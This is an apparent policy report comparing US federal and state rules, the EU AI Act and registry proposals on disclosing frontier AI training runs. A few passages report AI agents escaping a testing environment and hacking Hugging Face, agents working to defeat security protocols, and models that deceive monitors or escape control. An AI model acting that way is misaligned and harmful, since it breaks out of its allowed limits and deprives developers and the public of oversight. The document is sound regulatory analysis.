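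On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence", its new official term for AI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of safeguards, a "morally binding" commitment and possible later legislation. The Vice President used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026) is more critical, describing the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*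 as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

None of these commitments includes telling the government that a training run has begun. An auditor with good access would probably find out about one, but would have no duty under them to tell Commerce. The accord also covers only the companies that signed it, which are among the easiest developers in the world to find. It doesn't help a government worried about an unreported run elsewhere.

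### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It has not become law. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

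The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with a section headed "Registration and disclosure", would bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at Commerce. The department would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The bill again sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, but it avoids the ambiguity in the Commerce proposal by expressly counting operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes after the original run.

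The statement, however, lists the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people, not its models or training runs. The developer renews it every year or when those details change. Once registered, a developer could start five runs in a year without adding anything to the register.

A new developer's first run could also finish before the developer had to register. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and it has 90 days to register after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer. If it already met the bill's financial tests, the 90 days would begin when the run did, and the run in the scale example would be over by the time they ended.

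The financial tests also let some developers avoid registration. A developer counts as large only if it has both had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not have to register, however powerful its model. This is an odd result for a law about catastrophic risk, because outsiders are least likely to notice the work of a company with no customers.

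Other parts of the bill would give the government more information, though usually at a later stage:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model when it released the model, or before.
- Every frontier developer would report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred.
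- Large developers would send Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.
- The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an assessor licensed by Commerce. The assessor would have access to records, staff and systems and would report to the company and the government at least every six months.

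The quarterly summaries are the most useful of these for detecting unannounced development. They could alert the government to a powerful model that a company was using internally and had not released, although they cover the risks of using a model, so they would generally come after the company had a usable one. An assessor would almost certainly notice a training run on tens of thousands of chips and might well mention it, but the bill does not require the assessor's report to list training runs, and only companies already on the government's list would have an assessor.

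Members of the public could also report critical safety incidents confidentially. An engineer who knew about an unregistered run would have trouble using this channel, because the bill does not list training a model without registering as an incident.

The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day. For a 90-day run, that is $900,000, or less than 1% of the run's cost at the rental price assumed above. The fine for breaking most of the other transparency duties is up to $1 million a day. If the aim were to find developers who stay off the register, reserving the larger fine for them would make more sense.

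The bill also goes further than Executive Order 14110 in one respect. If the Secretary of Commerce found that developing a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could order the company to suspend its development, not just its release. However, the Secretary would need to know that a training run was under way to stop it, and the bill does not require the company to disclose this.

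## Do the laws of California, New York and Illinois amount to a registry?

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will each publish a list of large frontier developers. California's older law does not create such a list. None of the three states requires a developer to report an individual training run. Like the federal FRONTIER Act, the New York and Illinois laws would register companies. All three states also require public reports on released models and confidential reports on risks and accidents.

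California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because any company selling advanced models nationwide will have to comply with all of them.

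### Who must file what

The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to an earlier model. Counting these operations together avoids a problem in the Commerce Department's proposal, which would have let a company describe one large project as two smaller runs. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

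Most of the duties apply only to companies that pass both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out soon after California passed its law. Few models had then been trained with more than 10^26 operations. There are still only a handful, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

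The table compares the main duties. It draws on the Californian text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in the version the Illinois Senate passed.

| Duty | Trigger | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
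| Disclosure statement (large developers) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | None | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services, every two years | To the state emergency agency, every year |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Being a large developer | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Published transparency report (all frontier developers) | Releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release |
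| Confidential summary of risk from internal use (large developers) | Any assessment of that risk | To the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | To the same office, every three months or on an agreed schedule | To the emergency agency, every three months or on an agreed schedule |
| Confidential incident report (all frontier developers) | A critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
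| Independent audit (large developers) | Each year | None | None | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine (large developers) | Breaking the duties above | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; also $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Same as New York |

If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

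Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report when they release a model and must report incidents, but they face no fines because the general penalty sections cover only large developers. A laboratory with billions in funding but little revenue would not count as large, as under the FRONTIER Act. If it trained a model and never released it, the only filing any of these states could require from it would be an incident report.

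### Training can make a company a frontier developer without triggering a report

In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Illinois's definition does not mention intent, so a company there might argue that it does not qualify until the run has passed that threshold.

None of the three texts imposes a new duty on a company already on the list when it starts another training run. The company must provide a transparency report when it releases the model and an incident report if something goes badly wrong. It must also keep its framework, disclosure statement and risk summaries up to date, but those duties apply because it is a large developer, however many runs it starts.

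Release also has a narrow meaning. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Outside testers could therefore use a model for months before the developer had to publish a transparency report.

These laws are more useful when a rich company trains its first frontier model. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue that had never trained one would become a large frontier developer on the day it started. California would require it to publish a safety framework, with no grace period. New York would forbid it to develop a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a disclosure statement on file. An official who saw either document would have good reason to suspect that a large run had begun or was about to. For that one run, the result is close to prospective registration. But the leading AI companies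 have already trained frontier models, so officials would learn nothing from these laws about when those companies start their next runs.

There is some doubt even about the first run, because all three laws repeat the "was trained" wording of Executive Order 14110. A company could argue that New York's ban does not apply until the run has passed 10^26 operations. A court would probably reject this, since developing a model ordinarily includes training it, but the laws would be clearer if they mentioned models in training.

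### New York's disclosure statement

The disclosure statement is the closest thing to a registry entry in these laws. It must give:

- the developer's name and every name under which it does business
- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- its significant owners
- three people whom officials can contact

A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. These details could help officials connect a little-known laboratory with a wealthy parent, which matters because the $500 million revenue threshold counts affiliates' revenue. A company therefore cannot avoid the threshold by training its model through a new subsidiary.

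The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. It also pays a share of the cost of administering the law. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

Anyone can compare that list with public announcements. If a company launches a model that outside researchers estimate took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and the company isn't on the list, a journalist can ask why. Companies on the list also have a small reason to ask, because another contributor would reduce their share of the costs. But nobody can make this comparison for a company that has announced nothing.

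After notice and a hearing, a developer can be fined $1,000 a day for a missing statement, or $90,000 for a 90-day run. The attorney general might also be able to seek up to $1 million, because the general penalty covers failure to send any required document. The law does not give the office grounds to reject a complete statement, so it creates a filing requirement, not a licence.

The law also applies only to models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Crowell & Moring think each of the three laws applies to any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state. On that reading, the New York law is very broad for released models, but an unreleased model needs some other connection to the state. There may be no such connection if engineers in San Francisco train a model in a Texas data centre and do not release it. The law probably applies if part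 of the team works in Manhattan, though it is unclear how much of the work must happen there. It also exempts academic research at accredited New York universities and the state's Empire AI consortium.

New York may not need a new law to turn its list of companies into a register of runs. The statement that developers file must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can adopt rules that add reporting requirements for safety and transparency. If the office required a list of frontier models in training, a new run would make the old statement out of date, and the developer would have to renew it. Companies would probably object that the legislature had already chosen the contents of the statement and that none of the items concerns training. They might win, but the wording gives the office a reasonable case.

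Illinois copied most of the section, including the daily fine and the published list, but requires renewal every year. Its version has the same phrase about required information, so the state's emergency agency could try the same thing.

### California's summaries of internal-use risk

California's rule on internal use covers models that nobody outside the company can see. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their own use of frontier models. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone to build a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

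For example, a company might let an unreleased model write much of its software. If the company studies whether the model could sabotage that software or evade monitoring, the company's next summary must cover the study. The state could therefore learn about a powerful model long before the public does. The other two states have adopted the same idea.

The summary is still a poor substitute for notice of a run. A company does not have to name the model in it, or say when training began or how many operations it used. The company could assess all its internal models together and summarise the results in a few paragraphs, and an official reading them might not realise that one of the models was new. The duty covers risk from using a model, so a danger that arose only during training, such as an attempt to steal a half-finished model, would not belong in the summary.

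The word "any" creates another weakness, because a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The company must still publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, and it can be fined for ignoring that framework. But the company writes the framework itself, so if it promises one assessment a year, the state may receive results once a year.

California also lets the developer choose a reasonable schedule other than every three months if it tells the office in writing. New York and Illinois require the authority to agree to the alternative schedule.

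Few people will read California's internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff who need the information, and they are exempt from public records requests. The law expressly allows the office to pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not expressly allow the same for the summaries. New York's law does allow its office to share summaries with other government bodies. California's annual public report will cover incidents, so it need not disclose how many summaries the office received.

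According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries. The change protects trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it also leaves researchers and campaigners with no record of internal AI models comparable to the medical registries they check.

### One training run under three laws

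Suppose a San Francisco company had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and has already released a frontier model. Some of its engineers work on new models in its New York and Chicago offices. In January 2027 it files its disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. It then trains a model in Texas and keeps it for internal use.

- **1 February 2027:** The company begins a 90-day run of 3 × 10^26 operations. It owes no notice to any state. Its disclosure statements are still accurate, because its owners, offices and contacts are the same.
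- **Early March:** The run passes 10^26 operations. The company still owes nothing.
- **Early May:** Pre-training ends and post-training begins. Outside testers get access to the model, but the company does not have to publish a transparency report, because testing does not count as release.
- **15 June:** The company's engineers start using the model to write code and design experiments. The published framework describes how the company decides whether to use a model extensively inside the business. Readers cannot tell that it has just made such a decision.
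- **10 July:** The company finishes an assessment of the risks from internal use.
- **30 September:** The next quarterly summary is due in California. New York and Illinois should receive theirs at about the same time, assuming the same schedule.
- **January 2028:** The company releases the model and publishes a transparency report.

State officials could first hear about the model on 30 September, eight months after training began and more than three months after the engineers started using it. If the company had finished its assessment in June, the summary could have arrived at the end of that month. Under a six-month schedule in California, it might not have arrived until December. Officials would still have to recognise from the summary that it described a new model. The public would have no official notice for almost a year.

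The states could find out sooner if there were an incident. If the model escaped the company's control in July and someone was injured as a result, the company would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days. It would not have to send these reports if the run succeeded without incident.

If the company's revenue were $300 million, it would not have to file the disclosure statements or the quarterly summaries. Its first report would be due when it released the model, and if it used the model only internally, a state might never learn of it. Illinois's annual audit covers only large developers. Even then, the auditor checks compliance with the framework and reporting rules and, like the assessor under the FRONTIER Act, does not have to list training runs.

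### The first year in California

Only California has a year of experience with its law, and most of the record is confidential. The state's Office of Emergency Services runs an online portal where developers submit risk summaries and incident reports, and where the public can also report incidents. Before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) warned that nobody could obtain the incident reports through a records request, and that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor might be redacted. It is hard to tell how many reports the office has received, because its first annual report, which will contain anonymised information about incidents, is not due until January 2027 at the earliest.

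The definition of an incident in California's SB 53 was too narrow to cover a serious case in 2026. Agents built by OpenAI broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said it had been running an internal evaluation, according to KQED. The state concluded that the hack did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

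A damaging hack can easily fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer's monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Otherwise, the harm must come from one of the catastrophic risks described in the law. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm in the same late changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

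Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. According to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, SB 1047 would have required safety tests, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down quickly.

Newsom has since moved towards some of these ideas. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state published recommendations two months later for mandatory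 standards, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. The recommendations would also require independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

Verification during training could do more to help detect new models than anything in SB 53, because a verifier must know that a run exists to examine it. The recommendations are not yet law, though, and Moses points out that Californian bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass. Moses also describes two laws that Newsom signed in September. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a mandatory registry from 2029, but the registry will list people who audit AI systems, not the systems or their training runs.

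In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and disputed the group's reading of the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, and no such suit appears to have become public.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 a critical first step. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government checks their claims. California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. The report also urges the state to get better information about serious incidents and build its capacity to evaluate models. The first year's evidence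 suggests that companies' side of the bargain is further along than the government's. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a developer's computers or training records.

### Does safety practice matter more than notice of runs?

Legislators had a good reason to focus on safety practices. Officials already know who the leading developers are and can assume that they are training new models, so a notice that one of them began a large run on 1 February would add fairly little. It would be more useful to know whether the company tests the model for dangerous abilities, protects it from theft and has a plan for stopping it.

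The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that timely disclosures give the state the information it needs while leaving companies free to experiment. Requiring notice of every run might also have lost the sponsors votes, since, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the more modest state bills that reflected existing industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed.

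The Midas Project's complaint is probably the best evidence for transparency about practice. Whether or not the complaint was right, the group could check OpenAI's conduct because the law required the company to publish a framework, which the group compared with what OpenAI disclosed about the model it released. A confidential notice of the training run would not have allowed this comparison. Readers of trial registries do something similar when they compare a published paper with the primary outcome that the researchers registered in advance.

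But outsiders can make that comparison only if the company releases the model. If the company uses the model only internally, they can read its promise but have no public account of whether it followed through. Transparency about practice also works only with companies that acknowledge they are frontier developers. If a company has never published a framework or filed a statement, officials have no promise to check and no reason to investigate.

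The states could keep their existing requirements and also have each quarterly summary list every frontier model in training, with its name, the date the run began and the planned number of operations. The cost would be trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, and the states could keep the information confidential. A dishonest company could leave a model out, but it would then have sent the state a false document. In the example above, an honest company would have told California about its run by 31 March, two months after the run began, instead of at the end of September.

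## Which rules and proposals come closest to registering a run before it starts?

The EU's AI Act comes closest among the rules in force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission expects developers to work out whether it will before training begins. The best-known proposals for an AI registry would let a developer wait to register a model until it was ready to release it.

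### How the European rule works

Article 51 of the Act defines a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of widespread harm that arises from capabilities matching those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure those capabilities before training, so the Act presumes that a model has them if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model has passed the threshold or the developer knows that it will.

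Because the two weeks can run from the moment the developer knows, the deadline can fall before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a procedure:

1. Before the main pre-training run, the developer estimates how many operations it will use to train the model, including later stages such as fine-tuning.
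2. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If the estimate is lower, the developer keeps count during training and afterwards, and notifies the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) reasons that a company can know roughly how much compute a large run will use before it starts, because it has to plan the run and reserve the chips. An earlier draft did not discuss notification in detail, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

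A developer can make the estimate in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they are expected to reach, as in the earlier scale example. The other is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so a company that has settled on those two figures can tell, before renting any chips, that it will have to notify.

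The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in estimates of training compute. A company that expects to use 9 × 10^24 operations could use 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within that margin. It would owe no notice at the start, but would owe one as soon as it realised that the run would cross the 10^25 threshold.

The notice can be very short. The developer gives the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and explains how it made the estimate. The guidelines do not require the run's start date, the data centre or the model's purpose. A trial registry entry contains far more, but the European notice does identify the company and the very large model it is training, which is what a government looking for unreported runs most needs to know.

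### How early the notice arrives

Suppose a company reserves its chips on 1 March for a run that begins on 1 May, and calculates on the same day that the run will exceed 10^25 operations. Its notice is due by 15 March, more than six weeks before training starts. If the company instead makes the calculation on 30 April, its notice is due by 14 May, when a 90-day run would be about 15% complete. A run planned to use 10^26 operations would already have passed the European threshold of 10^25 by then.

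The second notice would be late by the standard of the journal editors who require trials to be registered before the first patient joins, but on time under American law, which gives sponsors 21 days after the first participant enrols. So the European rule will often lead to registration before a run starts, but does not guarantee it.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report published by the Commission's own research centre, propose that developers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. This would be a better trigger because a commitment usually leaves a dated contract or budget decision, whereas an inspector would struggle to prove when a company first knew how big its run would be. The same report recommends clarifying how certain a developer must be before the two weeks begin.

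The rule also registers models, not runs. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model. A company that has notified once could apparently use several times the original compute on reinforcement learning without sending a second notice. The Commission is stricter with companies that modify someone else's model. If the original model has systemic risk and the modification uses more than a third of the operations used to train the original, the second company must notify too, even if its own work stays below 10^25 operations.

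The Act places the duty on a "provider", defined as someone who puts a model on the European market. A company training a model for release in Europe is clearly supposed to notify in advance, but it is much less clear what a company without such plans must do. Orrick points out that the guidelines barely explain how the obligations apply before release, although the Commission had said its AI Office would clarify this.

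### Contested notices and missing ones

A developer may argue that its model passed the threshold but, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to make the argument in the notification, so the Commission learns about the model either way. The developer bears the burden of proof and can rely on forecast test scores if it hasn't finished training. It cannot base the argument on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage the risk rather than evidence that there is none. Its other obligations continue while the Commission decides.

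These arguments may succeed more often as frontier models improve, because the legal test compares a model with the most advanced models of the day. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is already about 50 times the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, so a model that barely passes the threshold will sometimes be well behind the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts a developer's argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

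The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without a notice from the developer, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists. If it discovers a model that the developer should have reported, it can also fine the developer. The developer's duties then date back to when the model first qualified, so hiding the model does not postpone them. But Article 52 does not help the Commission find unreported models.

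The maximum fine under the European rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million. New York's daily fines for a missing disclosure statement could total $90,000 over a 90-day run. The European rule also has no revenue test, so a laboratory with rich investors and no sales, which avoids most of the American filings, would have to notify if it intended to release the model in Europe. If it didn't, it could be fined up to €15 million, which is about the cost of renting chips at $2 an hour each for a run of 10^25 operations.

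### What the Commission has done so far

The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025. The Commission expected companies that were already training such models for the European market to notify it within two weeks. It could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026, and developers of models released before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Companies submit notices through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

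Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Sixteen months after the duty to notify began, neither an official list nor a count of the notifications appears to be public. The Commission may leave out trade secrets, but the names of models that Europeans can already use seem unlikely to qualify. Researchers could check a published list for missing released models, as they will be able to check New York's list for missing companies.

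The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional obligations. So the Office must have its own working list, though it isn't clear how much of it came from notifications and how much from news reports. A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), says there were more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the Commission has not published all the names.

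Questionnaires could be more useful than the notification rule for finding unreported runs, provided the Office sent them to every company with enough chips. The Act allows fines for misleading answers. The US Commerce Department sent its questionnaires only to developers it already knew about.

In September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models if necessary. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. A recall is a strong threat to a company with European customers, but it has no effect on a model that is still in training.

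There appears to be no public record of a fine for a missing notification. The Commission has had fining powers for only four months, so this is weak evidence about how strict it will be. Its limited capacity is a better reason to doubt enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work. Thirty-six people can read the notices from a few dozen companies, but they would find it much harder to search for a company that had sent none.

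### Registries that wait for release

In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry because they thought governments need to know who is training the most sophisticated models, but they set no deadline for registering before training. Developers would have to describe a model's "known capabilities", which assumes that the model already exists. The main sanction is a ban on deploying or using an unregistered model, so a company could finish a run and study the result for a year without breaking the ban. They wanted the threshold set slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and suggested that the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the registry.

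Hadfield's 2026 paper added the power to suspend a registration, which would help officials once a model was in use but wouldn't tell them about a run any sooner.

McKernon and colleagues worked out the design in much more detail. Under their example thresholds, a developer would register a model if any of these were true:

- It used at least 10^26 operations in training.
- Its training data contained at least 10^14 tokens.
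- It has at least 10^12 weights active while it runs.
- It used at least 10^23 operations, and either its training data came mainly from a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or tests had shown that it could help people cause harm in one.

Using several measures makes it harder for a developer to stay out of the registry by using fewer operations. The last test would also cover some small specialised models.

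To save paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family of related models under its most capable members. A new version would need a full entry only if it was 20% larger than the previous best on a measure such as training operations, or if it did markedly better on a test of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise the developer would just report the new version's name. This is sensible for minor updates, but a developer could exploit it by training five successive versions, each with 15% more operations than the last. The fifth would use twice as many operations as the original, and none of the five would need a full entry on that measure. The developer would eventually have to start a new family, because the proposal limits each family to two years.

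| | EU AI Act | Hadfield and colleagues | McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Size and capabilities slightly above GPT-4 | Any of four tests, including 10^26 operations |
| Timing | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before public deployment, then updates twice a year |
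| Content | Estimated operations and how the developer calculated them | Size, training methods, data and known capabilities | Developer's details, size, operations, data, architecture, hardware, security, test results, uses and monitoring |
| Public access | Confidential notices; a public list of models that the Commission must publish | Developers report only to the government, which protects trade secrets and shares other information with the public | Anyone can check whether a model is registered; the rest is confidential |
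| Consequence of not registering | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and designation | A ban on deploying or using the model | Fines based on turnover, and penalties for businesses that use the model |

Only the European rule would regularly produce an entry before training starts, and even that falls short of the medical standard when a company makes its estimate at the last minute. Its entries are also not public, so outsiders can't check them as they can those in a trial registry. The two registry proposals have much fuller entries but would collect them after training, which is like registering a drug trial when the company applies to sell the drug. The US Commerce Department's unfinished rule would have registered runs in advance for companies that planned ahead, but the timing depended on quarterly filing dates.

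A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to build superhuman AI, would also require developers to declare runs in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10^24 operations and require countries to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to an international body before they began. This would meet the medical standard on timing. But about three chips running for 90 days would reach the lower limit, so a great many university groups would have to file. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation as the treaty would allow, so frontier runs would be banned and the register would contain only smaller ones.

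### Why not register earlier?

McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration and compared it with the rules for clinical trials. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it during testing. In the long term, they want governments to have insight into models during development. For now, they chose to tie registration to deployment because early information would be less reliable, developers train many models that they never release, and monitoring development would require a larger agency with more expertise.

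The point about reliability is true but doesn't justify waiting. Researchers register a trial's plan before they know its results, then add the results later. A developer could likewise register the planned number of operations before a run and the test results afterwards. The European guidelines show that a regulator can ask for an early estimate and tolerate some error in it. It would also be useful to know if the final total was three times the plan.

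A government can't learn from a product launch about a model that is never released, so a registry that left such models out would lose its most useful entries. Leaving them out would also save developers little work, because a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million in chip rental, and few companies will do many of those as casual experiments.

The argument about the agency's capacity is the strongest of the three. The European AI Office has more powers than most regulators and still has few staff to check what companies tell it. But a government could start with a short notice like the European one, which doesn't take a large staff to process.

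### Cost and trade secrets

Companies may object that registration would slow them down, especially if it began to cover start-ups. McKernon and colleagues reply that developers would mostly hand over information they already have, and would not have to run new safety tests or get a licence. They also prefer updates twice a year to the quarterly reports that Commerce proposed, which they thought would create constant administrative pressure. Their reply is convincing on paperwork, since even the Commerce rule would have taken each company only a few hundred hours a year.

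Some companies will worry less about the form than about the regulation that might follow. McKernon and colleagues say they don't intend the registry as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licences, compulsory audits and mandatory off switches among the things it would make possible. A company that opposes those measures has a reason to oppose the registry, however short the form is. A more honest reply is that a government would still have to justify each measure separately, and would do so better if it knew what the industry was building.

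Trade secrets are a more serious problem. An entry could reveal a model's design, its data sources or how much computation a company thinks its next product needs. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers describe their models and data only to the government, without handing over the models or data themselves. The government would protect trade secrets but share other information with the public. McKernon and colleagues add that a public register could help people misuse models or encourage rivals to race. As a compromise, they propose a search page that shows customers only whether a model is registered.

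That page would help a customer who already knew the model's name, but it would not help a researcher find unannounced runs. Regulators could protect secrets and still allow outside checks by publishing a few facts about each run later. A year after a run began, for instance, they could release the developer's name, the start date and the rough number of operations. By then, most of the information would have lost its commercial value, and anyone with evidence of a large run could check whether its developer had declared it.

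## Which frontier development can stay undisclosed without breaking a rule?

Much frontier development can stay undisclosed, at least in the United States. If training a model takes no more than 10^26 operations, a company can use it for its own research without telling any official, even if the model outperforms everything on the market. Above that threshold, a large developer must send the states confidential summaries of any assessment it makes of the risks from internal use, but it does not have to tell the public anything until it releases the model. Europe's threshold is 10^25 operations, though it is doubtful whether the duty to notify covers a model the developer never intends to offer there.

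A journalist who discovered such a model might fairly call it undisclosed frontier development, but the company could have followed every rule. This is possible partly because the rules rely on operation counts, which are becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, and partly because most public reports are due at release, which the company schedules.

### The case for and against counting operations

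Heim and Koessler's practical reasons for counting operations still hold. A developer knows the total before it has a model to test, and an inspector can compare that total with the company's chip rentals. The argument against is that operations are only an input, and developers constantly find ways to get a more capable model from the same number of them, through cleaner data, better network designs and better training methods.

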